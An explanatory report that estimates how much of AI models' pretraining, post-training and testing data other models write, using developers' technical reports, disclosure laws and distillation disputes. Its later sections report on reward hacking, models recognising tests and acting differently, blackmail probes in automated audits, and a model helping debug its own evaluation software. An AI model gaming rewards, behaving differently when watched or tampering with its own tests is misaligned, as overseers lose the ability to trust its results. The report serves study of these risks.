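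Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of AI-written functions, wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written ones, and flags 29 percent of the functions in a collection. The true share is then 32 percent. If it instead wrongly flags 15 percent of human-written functions, the true share is only about 22 percent. Researchers can correct for these errors when they know the error rates, but the rates may change as new models write in different styles and as programmers pick up habits from the AI code they read.

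## How much of the text used in pretraining is written by models?

Developers show a model the same text many times during pretraining, so a small set of AI-written text can make up a large part of training. The share written by models therefore depends on whether repeats are counted. The most detailed figures come from open-weight models, which anyone can download. At least 55 percent of the tokens in the pretraining of Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic, but they came from only about 18 percent of its distinct text. OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they train on synthetic data but don't give a share.

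### How a model writes pretraining text

One method is to have a model write textbook-like material. For phi-1.5, an early model in Microsoft's Phi series, the team chose 20,000 topics and generated roughly 20 billion tokens about science, daily life and common sense. Samples of web text in the prompts made the results more varied. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the only human-written part of the 27 billion training tokens was 6 billion tokens of code, so about 78 percent of the data was synthetic. This was a very small training set by current standards.

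Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) generated training text for Phi-4 from passages of human text instead of topics (*Phi-4 Technical Report*). They selected web pages, books and code with educational value, split them into passages, and scored each passage for its factual and reasoning content. A model turned the best passages into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks, then criticised and revised its own drafts. Minor errors in a source passage could badly damage the text derived from it, so the team put a lot of effort into cleaning the human text first.

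The team did this mainly to make the text easier to learn from, rather than to make up for a shortage of human text. A person's solution to a maths problem may begin with the final answer, because people write and edit in any order. A model that learns by predicting the next token would have to produce that answer before doing any of the working. A solution written by a model builds up to the answer.

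Rephrasing stays closer to the source, because a model restates an existing document in another style or format, such as by turning a web page into questions and answers. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese developer Moonshot, describes prompting a model to rewrite factual texts in various styles and from different perspectives. The team splits long documents into segments, has the model rewrite them in order with the surrounding text as context, and joins the results. It then checks that each new passage still means the same as the original.

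*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes a system that translates English web documents into 12 Indic languages. Automatic checks filter the translations, and people review only a sample.

A third method produces problems with solutions and filters them. Abdin and colleagues collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. They discarded a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct, which removes occasional slips but not mistakes the model makes consistently. Code was easier to check because the team could run it against tests.

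Developers also use models to generate questions. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a paper on a model with 550 billion parameters, NVIDIA describes extracting factual statements from encyclopedia articles and having a model write a question about each. The team also used the training questions of public benchmarks as patterns for new ones.

Developers also use models to select human-written text for training. Abdin and colleagues had a language model label about a million examples, trained small classifiers on those labels, and used the classifiers to pick the best pages from huge collections of web text. A model's labels can therefore shape nearly all of its successor's training data, even if none of that data is AI-written.

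### One mixture, two shares

Phi-4's report gives the size of each data source in unique tokens and the number of passes the model made over it. A source's share of training is its unique tokens multiplied by its number of passes, divided by the total of about 10 trillion training tokens. The table also shows each source's share of the unique text, calculated from the published sizes.

| Source | Unique tokens | Passes | Share of unique text | Share of training |
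| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered web pages | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 | 40% | 15% |
| Rewritten web pages | 290 billion | 5.2 | 9% | 15% |
| Other synthetic text | 290 billion | 13.8 | 9% | 40% |
| Code, human and synthetic | 820 billion | 2.4 | 25% | 20% |
| Acquired sources, such as books and papers | 580 billion | 1.7 | 18% | 10% |

Training went through the 290 billion tokens of exercises and other new synthetic text 13.8 times, for a total of 4 trillion tokens. The set of filtered web pages was more than four times as large, but training went through it little more than once, so it supplied less than half as many training tokens. If training had used every source exactly once, this synthetic text would have made up 9 percent of the tokens instead of 40 percent.

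Adding the rewritten web pages brings the synthetic share to 55 percent of training and about 18 percent of unique text. Both are minimums, because the code also includes an unstated amount of synthetic material. If all the code were synthetic, the shares would be 75 and 43 percent. The figure for unique text is also approximate because the report elsewhere gives about 400 billion synthetic tokens before repetition, which matches neither 290 billion nor the 580 billion in the two synthetic rows together.

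### What newer reports disclose

Developers have since generated far more text, but its share of the pretraining data is often harder to calculate from their reports. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model from the American company Arcee AI and its partners. One partner, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion tokens, about 20 times the synthetic total for Phi-4. Around 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 800 billion were code.

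The developers trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, sampled proportionally from a mixture of 20 trillion. If every generated token appeared once in the mixture, the synthetic share would be slightly above 40 percent. But the report does not state how much generated text went into the mixture or how often it was repeated. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens for its six models, but that figure likewise does not show how much generated text the models were trained on.

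NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens. Web text, including both filtered human pages and synthetic versions, made up about 49 percent of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38 percent of the last 5 trillion, or about 46 percent overall. The synthetic share of all tokens could be lower than 46 percent, because that figure includes human pages, or higher, because other categories also contain synthetic text. NVIDIA does record the two kinds of web text separately. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a smaller model in the same family, lists them in different categories.

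NVIDIA releases much of its training data, so its choices also affect other developers' models. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of the model's 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens came from NVIDIA's collection. *dQwen3.5* (2026) describes a much smaller project that used only NVIDIA's data, in training runs of 50 to 100 billion tokens. Four synthetic code datasets alone supplied 20 percent of those tokens.

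NVIDIA used Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write many of the questions about facts and law in its training data. Other developers that train on this data are therefore using text from Alibaba's models, perhaps without generating any text themselves.

A precise percentage may describe a planned share of the training data instead of a measured one. NVIDIA assigned Indic text 10 percent of a 100-billion-token training run for its Nemotron 3.5 Super model. It notes that such figures set how often each source is sampled, and don't count the tokens used or the unique tokens available.

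### How much does synthetic text help?

The benefit of synthetic text depends partly on what it replaces. The Kimi Team trained an early version of K2 further in three ways and tested each result on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8 percent after ten passes over the original text, 27.4 percent after ten passes over a single rephrased version, and 28.9 percent after one pass over each of ten rephrased versions. Rephrasing therefore worked better than repetition. But the team rephrased its other large collections at most twice, so the finished model may not have the full gain from ten versions.

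Rephrasing has less of an advantage over human text that the model hasn't seen before. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares three training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, each using 10 billion tokens and starting from the same point. One run used real web text, one used synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents, and one used both. Their average benchmark scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, up from 0.373 at the start. The team chose the real text because it did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics, although differences this small may be due to chance. Together with the Kimi result, this suggests that rephrasing is most useful when a developer is short of good human text.

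Abdin and colleagues found a larger benefit from synthetic exercises and reasoning tasks. In training runs of equal length, models trained on 12 passes over the synthetic data scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, than models trained on 4 passes and more new web text. A 13-billion-parameter model then trained on synthetic data alone scored 12.1 points higher than the previous Phi model on a coding test, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the data, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. The new synthetic data also came from improved sources, so the higher share of synthetic data may not have caused the gains in coding.

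These results led the team to put web text back into the mixture. In trial runs with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, a mixture with more synthetic data scored 0.8 points higher on average than the final one, but 3 points lower on TriviaQA. The team accepted the lower average to get a model that knew more facts. Phi-4's 55 percent was therefore a compromise between reasoning and knowledge, and a team with other priorities might have chosen a different share.

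NVIDIA reports some larger gains from adding generated questions, written in the style of public benchmarks, to a 100-billion-token training run. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9 percent. The gain was 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and only 0.3 points in mathematics. NVIDIA did not use the benchmarks' test questions to generate the data, but part of the improvement may still come from practice with that kind of test.

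In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models, all much smaller than frontier models, to find the best mix of web text and model-rephrased text. With enough training data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. The best share of rephrased text depended on model size and the amount of data, but tended towards about 30 percent.

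That figure should not be applied to every kind of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that textbook-style text alone gave notably worse results in many areas, while Phi-4 did well with a much higher synthetic share. Kang and colleagues also judged models by how well they predicted text, whereas Microsoft looked mainly at test scores. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) treats the ratio as only one of several choices. Its experiments vary the prompt, the rephrasing model, the source text and the data mixed in with the result, and train a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination. The project used the best combination to produce FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token dataset.

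### Model collapse

Training on model output could also make later models worse, an effect known as model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and after several generations the models' output became repetitive or meaningless.

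Rare material disappears because of sampling. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a model trained on those documents can't learn the fact from them. Real models also make errors, which later models can inherit.

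This experiment discarded most or all of the human text at each step, which developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data with adding synthetic data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth generation had ten times the error of the first. When the data accumulated, the error grew as the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. Small language models also degraded in experiments that replaced the data, but not in those that accumulated it.

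The reply is convincing about runaway collapse, but it doesn't rule out smaller harms. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, argues from a mathematical model that even one synthetic example in 1,000 can eventually stop additional data from improving results. The paper defines collapse differently, as a model that stops improving rather than one that gets steadily worse. Kang and colleagues found no such degradation with rephrased text but saw signs of it in mixtures with textbook-style text.

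Microsoft's Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, one of the OpenAI models that helped produce its training data, on GPQA by 56.1 to 50.6 percent and on a set of competition mathematics problems by 80.4 to 74.6 percent. A model can thus outperform its teacher in some subjects, probably because filtering and revision make the training text better than the teacher's typical output. But models that Microsoft trained only on synthetic data had less factual knowledge and hallucinated more, as the research on collapse would predict. All of these results support keeping plenty of human text in the mixture.

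### What the closed developers disclose

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. In California, *Civil Code section 3111*, created by AB 2013, required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets by 1 January 2026. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, developers should document their use of synthetic data, among other things, and the law has no exemption for trade secrets.

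The law has produced little detail so far. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the subject in one sentence: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions datasets made with "synthetic distilled data", which suggests they contain other models' output. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many developers to base their statements on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

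According to the European Commission's explanatory notice, the EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using an official template. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the sources that providers must disclose. The template has fields for whether the provider used synthetic data, what kind it was (text, images, audio or video), and which models generated it.

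It does not require providers to state how much synthetic data they used. Providers give even the total amount of text only as one of three ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Maynard compared 11 summaries and found that GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were in this range, along with an open model of only three billion parameters.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, specialised internal models and models from other companies among the sources of the model's synthetic training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, names only types of model, such as large language models and speech-to-text models, but adds that some of the data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Both companies use their own earlier or unreleased models to make training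 data for new ones, but neither gives the share of training data that models generated.

Neither summary separates pretraining from later training. Several of the uses OpenAI lists, including instruction following and safety, are more typical of post-training. The documents are good evidence that these models were trained on synthetic data, but they don't show how much of it, if any, was used in pretraining.

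NVIDIA's summary for a smaller model, Nemotron Nano v2 VL, names the generating models more precisely. It lists six that produced synthetic data, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen series.

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, who publish *GPAI Training Transparency*, have found 80 of the EU summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one. They grade each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's received a C and a D+. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 received the lowest grades on the list, a D and an F, although the model's technical report gives the size of each data source and the number of times the model trained on it.

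## How much of the data used after pretraining is written by models?

At developers that publish figures, models write nearly all of the text used in post-training. NVIDIA reported that over 98 percent of this data was synthetic for a model it released in June 2024. People still write some of the tasks, set the standards for a good answer and check part of the output, but this work adds very little to the total amount of text.

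Post-training data has more parts than pretraining data. Fine-tuning uses prompts, which are questions or instructions, and example answers. Preference labels record which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a grader to score the results. For agents, it also needs an environment of files, programs and tools to work with. The model's attempts at the tasks also become training data.

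### Prompts and example answers

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that people annotated about 20,000 items, half of them for fine-tuning and half as ratings of answers. If the 98 percent figure for model-written data is a share of items, the full set contained more than a million.

Models wrote many of the prompts as well as the answers. NVIDIA had Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, list topics and subtopics, write questions about them, and make the questions more specific. NVIDIA also took prompts from a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Mixtral's answers to the synthetic prompts got higher helpfulness scores on average than its answers to the real ones, which suggests that the real prompts were harder. The 98 percent figure probably includes examples with human-written prompts, because it seems to count a user's question with a model's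 answer as synthetic.

Developers often collect example answers by rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to a question and a filter keeps the good ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used this method for R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept the correct ones. For some problems that a simple rule couldn't check, the company's earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compared the solutions with a reference answer. This produced about 600,000 examples. Roughly 200,000 more covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, and some of these were reused from V3's training data.

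| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

The general examples are 22 percent of the set by number but 6 percent by tokens, because the mathematics and code solutions are longer. Human checkers seem to have concentrated on these general examples. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reasoning for some of the answers, and annotators verified it.

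People also influenced how R1 writes. DeepSeek had first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Annotators rewrote some of that reasoning in a more conversational style. A model then rewrote more of it, imitating the annotators, and people checked the results. This set contained only thousands of examples, but R1's reinforcement learning started from a model trained on them.

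### Preference labels and graders

Developers originally got preference labels from people, who compared two answers and picked the better one. A reward model trained on these labels could then score new answers. In 2022 Anthropic replaced part of this human labelling with constitutional AI. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles. It then chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and these choices served as the preference labels for harmlessness. People wrote the principles and still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

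Later developers limited human input in other ways. NVIDIA used its 10,000 human ratings to train a reward model that scores five qualities of an answer, including correctness and verbosity. It then used that model to filter and rank synthetic answers. For R1, DeepSeek had V3 make the comparisons. V3 scored each pair four times, with the answers in random order because models tend to favour answers in a particular position. DeepSeek averaged the four scores and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

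By 2026, DeepSeek no longer used a separate reward model of this kind. For tasks without a simple check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes having the model in training grade its own attempts against a rubric, or list of criteria, while reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this works better than the older approach and needs only a minimal set of human annotations. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) had already described a similar method for creative writing and open-ended questions, in which the model compares pairs of its own answers.

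A model trained on model-made judgements can learn to score higher without getting better at the task, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek found that longer training on preference scores could lead to this, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. For mathematics and code, it relied on fixed rules that compare the result with a reference answer or run the program against tests. Training a model both to answer and to grade may make its grading harder to exploit, but a model that grades itself could also approve the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

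Fixed rules can depend on models too. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming-contest problems without public test cases and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate tests. The team threw out tests that gave wrong results on solutions known to be correct, then selected those that exposed faulty solutions.

### Environments that agents build for other agents

The Kimi Team used simulated tools to create much of its practice material for agents. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, in areas such as financial trading and robot control, so about 87 percent of the tools were synthetic. Models also generated thousands of agents with different tools and instructions, and wrote tasks for them with a rubric for each. One model then played the user while another simulated the tools, tracking what the agent had changed and sometimes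 returning a failure. A model judge kept only the attempts that met the rubric, which left tens of thousands of training examples. For coding, the team also used real programs, because a simulator can respond in ways that real software would not.

The South Korean company Upstage used the same approach on a larger scale. Its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes 161,608 simulated examples of tool use, totaling about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 8,000 each. Training on this data alone gave a score of 60 on Tau²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, without any reinforcement learning for such tasks.

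DeepSeek has since automated most of the work of building coding tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an agent starts from a public GitHub project or a recorded coding session. The agent checks that the project can run and that software can verify the results, picks a starting point in the project's history, and designs a task and the criteria for passing it. Another agent sets up the environment and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several agents attempt the task, and an inspector then checks the environment and the attempts for errors, mismatches between the task and its tests, and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes any problems, and the task is checked again. DeepSeek also trains the model to build better tasks, rewarding it for making them correct and difficult.

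DeepSeek left its training methods largely unchanged for this model and attributes essentially all of the gains from post-training to larger, more varied and more easily checked synthetic data and environments. This result doesn't show that agents build better tasks than people do, and DeepSeek calls the model's ability to construct its own tasks "far from perfect". People also supply most of the raw material. Employees and partner companies volunteer records of their work with the model, including its failures, and programmers outside the company wrote much of the code on GitHub.

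### The model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, models write nearly all the text, even if people write every task and grader. Suppose a person writes a maths problem of 122 tokens, the average length in DeepSeek's collection, and supplies the answer. If the model attempts it 16 times, as R1 did in training, and each attempt takes 5,000 tokens, the attempts total 80,000 tokens, or 99.8 percent of the text including the problem. Counting only the tokens the model trains on, its share is 100 percent, because the training formula applies only to the attempts.

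The person's answer still affects all of those tokens. Suppose a correct attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. DeepSeek's method subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct attempt gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. The Kimi Team therefore selects problems of moderate difficulty.

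R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million of its own attempts at problems (10,400 steps with 512 attempts each). After pretraining, DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for following a set format, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

### Tokens, tasks or judgements?

If a model had written the maths problem and its answer, the model's share of the trained tokens would still be 100 percent, even though people had done almost nothing. The token share therefore can't measure human influence in reinforcement learning. It is more useful for questions like how much text people would otherwise have had to write, or how far a model's habits and errors might pass to its successor.

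Counting tasks would distinguish these two cases. It also makes sense because the choice of tasks determines which skills the model practises. But a count gives a slight variation on an old exercise the same weight as a problem that took an expert a week to write. Credit is also hard to assign when a task combines a programmer's project, one agent's instructions and another agent's environment.

The argument for counting judgements is that rewards determine how training changes the model. In the maths example, one human answer determined the scores of 16 attempts. Similarly, NVIDIA used 10,000 human ratings to train the reward model that helped select the synthetic answers. Software and models produce nearly all scores, so counting every score would hide people's influence. It makes more sense to ask who produced the answer key, rubric, principles or ratings that the scores are based on.

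This question seems the best guide to human influence, although it doesn't give a neat percentage, because a single rubric can matter more than thousands of labels. By this measure, people have a much larger part in post-training than their share of the tokens suggests, though that part is probably shrinking as models write more of the rubrics and tests. The Kimi Team's experts wrote some complex prompts and rubrics, but models generated the rubrics for its simulated tool tasks.

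### Distillation from a developer's own models

The count also matters for distillation, in which a student model usually trains on tokens written by a stronger model, the teacher. For the V4 models, DeepSeek used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes all the text. At each point in that text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

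DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. The specialists were all DeepSeek's own, so this is a clear case of a developer's AI helping to build its successor. Developers also distil large models into small ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a routine way for frontier labs to make cheaper versions for customers.

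### Distillation from competitors

Anthropic mainly discusses unauthorised distillation there. It accuses three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the developers sought more than example answers. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against rubrics, using it as a grader for reinforcement learning, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

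Other American accounts are similar. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a similar allegation by OpenAI against Moonshot in September. That month, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six Chinese developers and describes distillation as the core of their AI development, not a supplement. It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

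The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which both came out after mid-2025, while R1 was released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of the DeepSeek models, but the list can't be right as written.

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the more specific accusation that the companies used fake accounts to get around the terms of service. DeepSeek's own account of its data covers only part of the dispute. DeepSeek states in its R1 paper that it put no synthetic data into V3's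 pretraining, though some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

The evidence that some Chinese developers trained on American models' output is fairly strong, because Anthropic traced accounts to specific staff and the allegations come from several organisations. The evidence on how much of their training data came from this source is much weaker. The NSA, CISA and FBI refer to billions of tokens across all six companies. That would be negligible in pretraining, where V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens, but R1's entire fine-tuning set contained only about 4.3 billion. Distilled text on this scale could therefore make up a large part of a model's post-training data. An exchange that supplies a task or a grade can also matter more than its length suggests.

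Delays at Chinese developers would be better evidence that distillation matters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. This claim comes from one unnamed person. Still, if the account is right, Z.AI had no equally good substitute for the American models' outputs, either from its own models or from human data.

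### What closed developers disclose and what they pay for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the figures needed for a similar breakdown of their post-training data. The open reports are the best available guide to these companies' methods, but the companies have more money to spend on human work and may use more of it.

Surge AI, an American company that sells human-written data and judgements to AI developers, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, according to press reports. This suggests that developers still needed human work that models couldn't replace. But the human share of the data can't be calculated from revenue, because an expert may spend a whole day writing one difficult task and its rubric, and the model may then write millions of tokens in its attempts to solve it.

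## How much of the testing is done by models?

When a developer tests a new model, other models now write test questions, simulate the users and software it interacts with, grade its answers, and read long records of its work for signs of trouble. No frontier developer seems to publish how much of its testing is done by models overall, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that the share is very high for some of these tasks. In the company's main test of a new model's behaviour, models conduct and score all the conversations, while people still write most of the scenarios.

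Ordinary software can score some tests, such as coding benchmarks, so model judges are mainly useful for the rest, like tests of whether an answer misled the user.

### From written questions to simulated users

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (December 2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to write test questions about traits such as political views and the wish to avoid being shut down. They also used models to filter out poor questions, and produced 154 datasets. Crowd workers agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the answer labels. The questions had short, fixed answers, so they measured which answer a model picked, not how it behaved over a long task.

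Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models' behaviour in whole conversations. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate, such as whether a model that oversees a company's email would use blackmail to protect its goals. A model called the auditor plans the test and invents the company, its emails and its tools. It then plays the user, makes up the results when the tested model uses a tool, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

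Models can write the scenarios too. With Bloom, a researcher only has to describe a behaviour, and can add example transcripts (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). A model works out how the behaviour might appear and writes detailed scenarios to provoke it. A model then acts out each scenario with the tested model, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues devised and generated tests of four behaviours in a few days. In the version now built into Petri, the system also produces the qualities for the judge to score (Meridian Labs, *Petri Bloom*).

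The choice of model for each job can change the result. Gupta and colleagues had different models act as the auditor in the same scenarios. One trait that the team had planted in the tested model raised the average score by about one point when GPT-5 was the auditor and by about six with the others. A test can therefore give a reassuring result because the auditor was bad at provoking the behaviour.

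Tested models can also often tell that a scenario is artificial, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. With this filter and more realistic seed instructions, the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47 percent. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well test transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent in audits for reward hacking. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which is some reassurance about the less realistic tests.

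The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic had a judge model assess readouts of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audit. In 43 percent of transcripts, the judge found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

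### How much Anthropic automates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions. The sessions are based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's method for an earlier model, lists 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios, so the audit has nearly doubled in size. The judge scores each transcript on several dozen qualities. With 40 qualities, that would be about 164,000 scores for one model, far more than people could assign by hand between releases.

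The share of this audit done by models depends on what is counted. People wrote most of the scenarios, but models conducted every session and assigned every score. For the wider assessment of the model's behaviour, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts and human experts read hundreds, which suggests people read no more than a few percent of them. Anthropic also pays crowd workers for some safety testing and brings in outside evaluators.

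Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best behaves as intended, based on its scores in the automated audit. Models also monitor training. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training episodes in which a model had cheated and been rewarded for it. On a large group of coding tasks, the rate of such episodes was about 0.06 percent for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models.

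A model may also work on the software that tests it. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use such access to influence its own results, and that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand. Anthropic considered the risk small, partly because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. This reasoning is somewhat circular if the evidence came from tests that the model had helped to repair. OpenAI similarly said that early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex had helped diagnose the model's test results.

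For the later Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Mythos 5, to check the draft alignment section against internal discussions. Mythos 5 rated the draft as accurate but flagged that it omitted some known gaps in the audit, including thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic published the review and agreed with its broad conclusions. Using an older model meant that Mythos 5.1 did not assess itself, but both models come from the same family.

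### Coding sessions and code review

Anthropic also uses Claude to judge Claude's everyday work. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Anthropic reports a success rate of 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly completed the user's tasks without needing correction. A session with a mistake that neither the engineer nor the judging model noticed would therefore count as a success.

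The rise is better evidence than the level, because a judge that was equally lenient throughout would have inflated both figures, so leniency alone can't explain a gain of 50 points. But newer models may make subtler mistakes that the judge misses more often, and Anthropic notes that changes in the mix of work can move the rate in the short term. The company doesn't report how often engineers agree with the judge.

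An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, before they reached users. Existing checks had missed all of these bugs. Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

The result is also little evidence of how well Claude reviews its own code. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers missed in code they wrote, but Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges. If Claude wrote a bug because it misunderstood part of the system, a Claude reviewer may misunderstand it too, so the catch rate could be lower for Claude's code than for the engineers'.

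### Do models favour their own answers?

A judge that gives its own answers high scores may be biased, or its answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these two explanations by comparing the judge's scores with reference judgements of the same answers. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 and other models' answers an average of 6. If the reference score for its own answers is 7.5, it has overrated them by 0.5 points, not the full 2-point difference.

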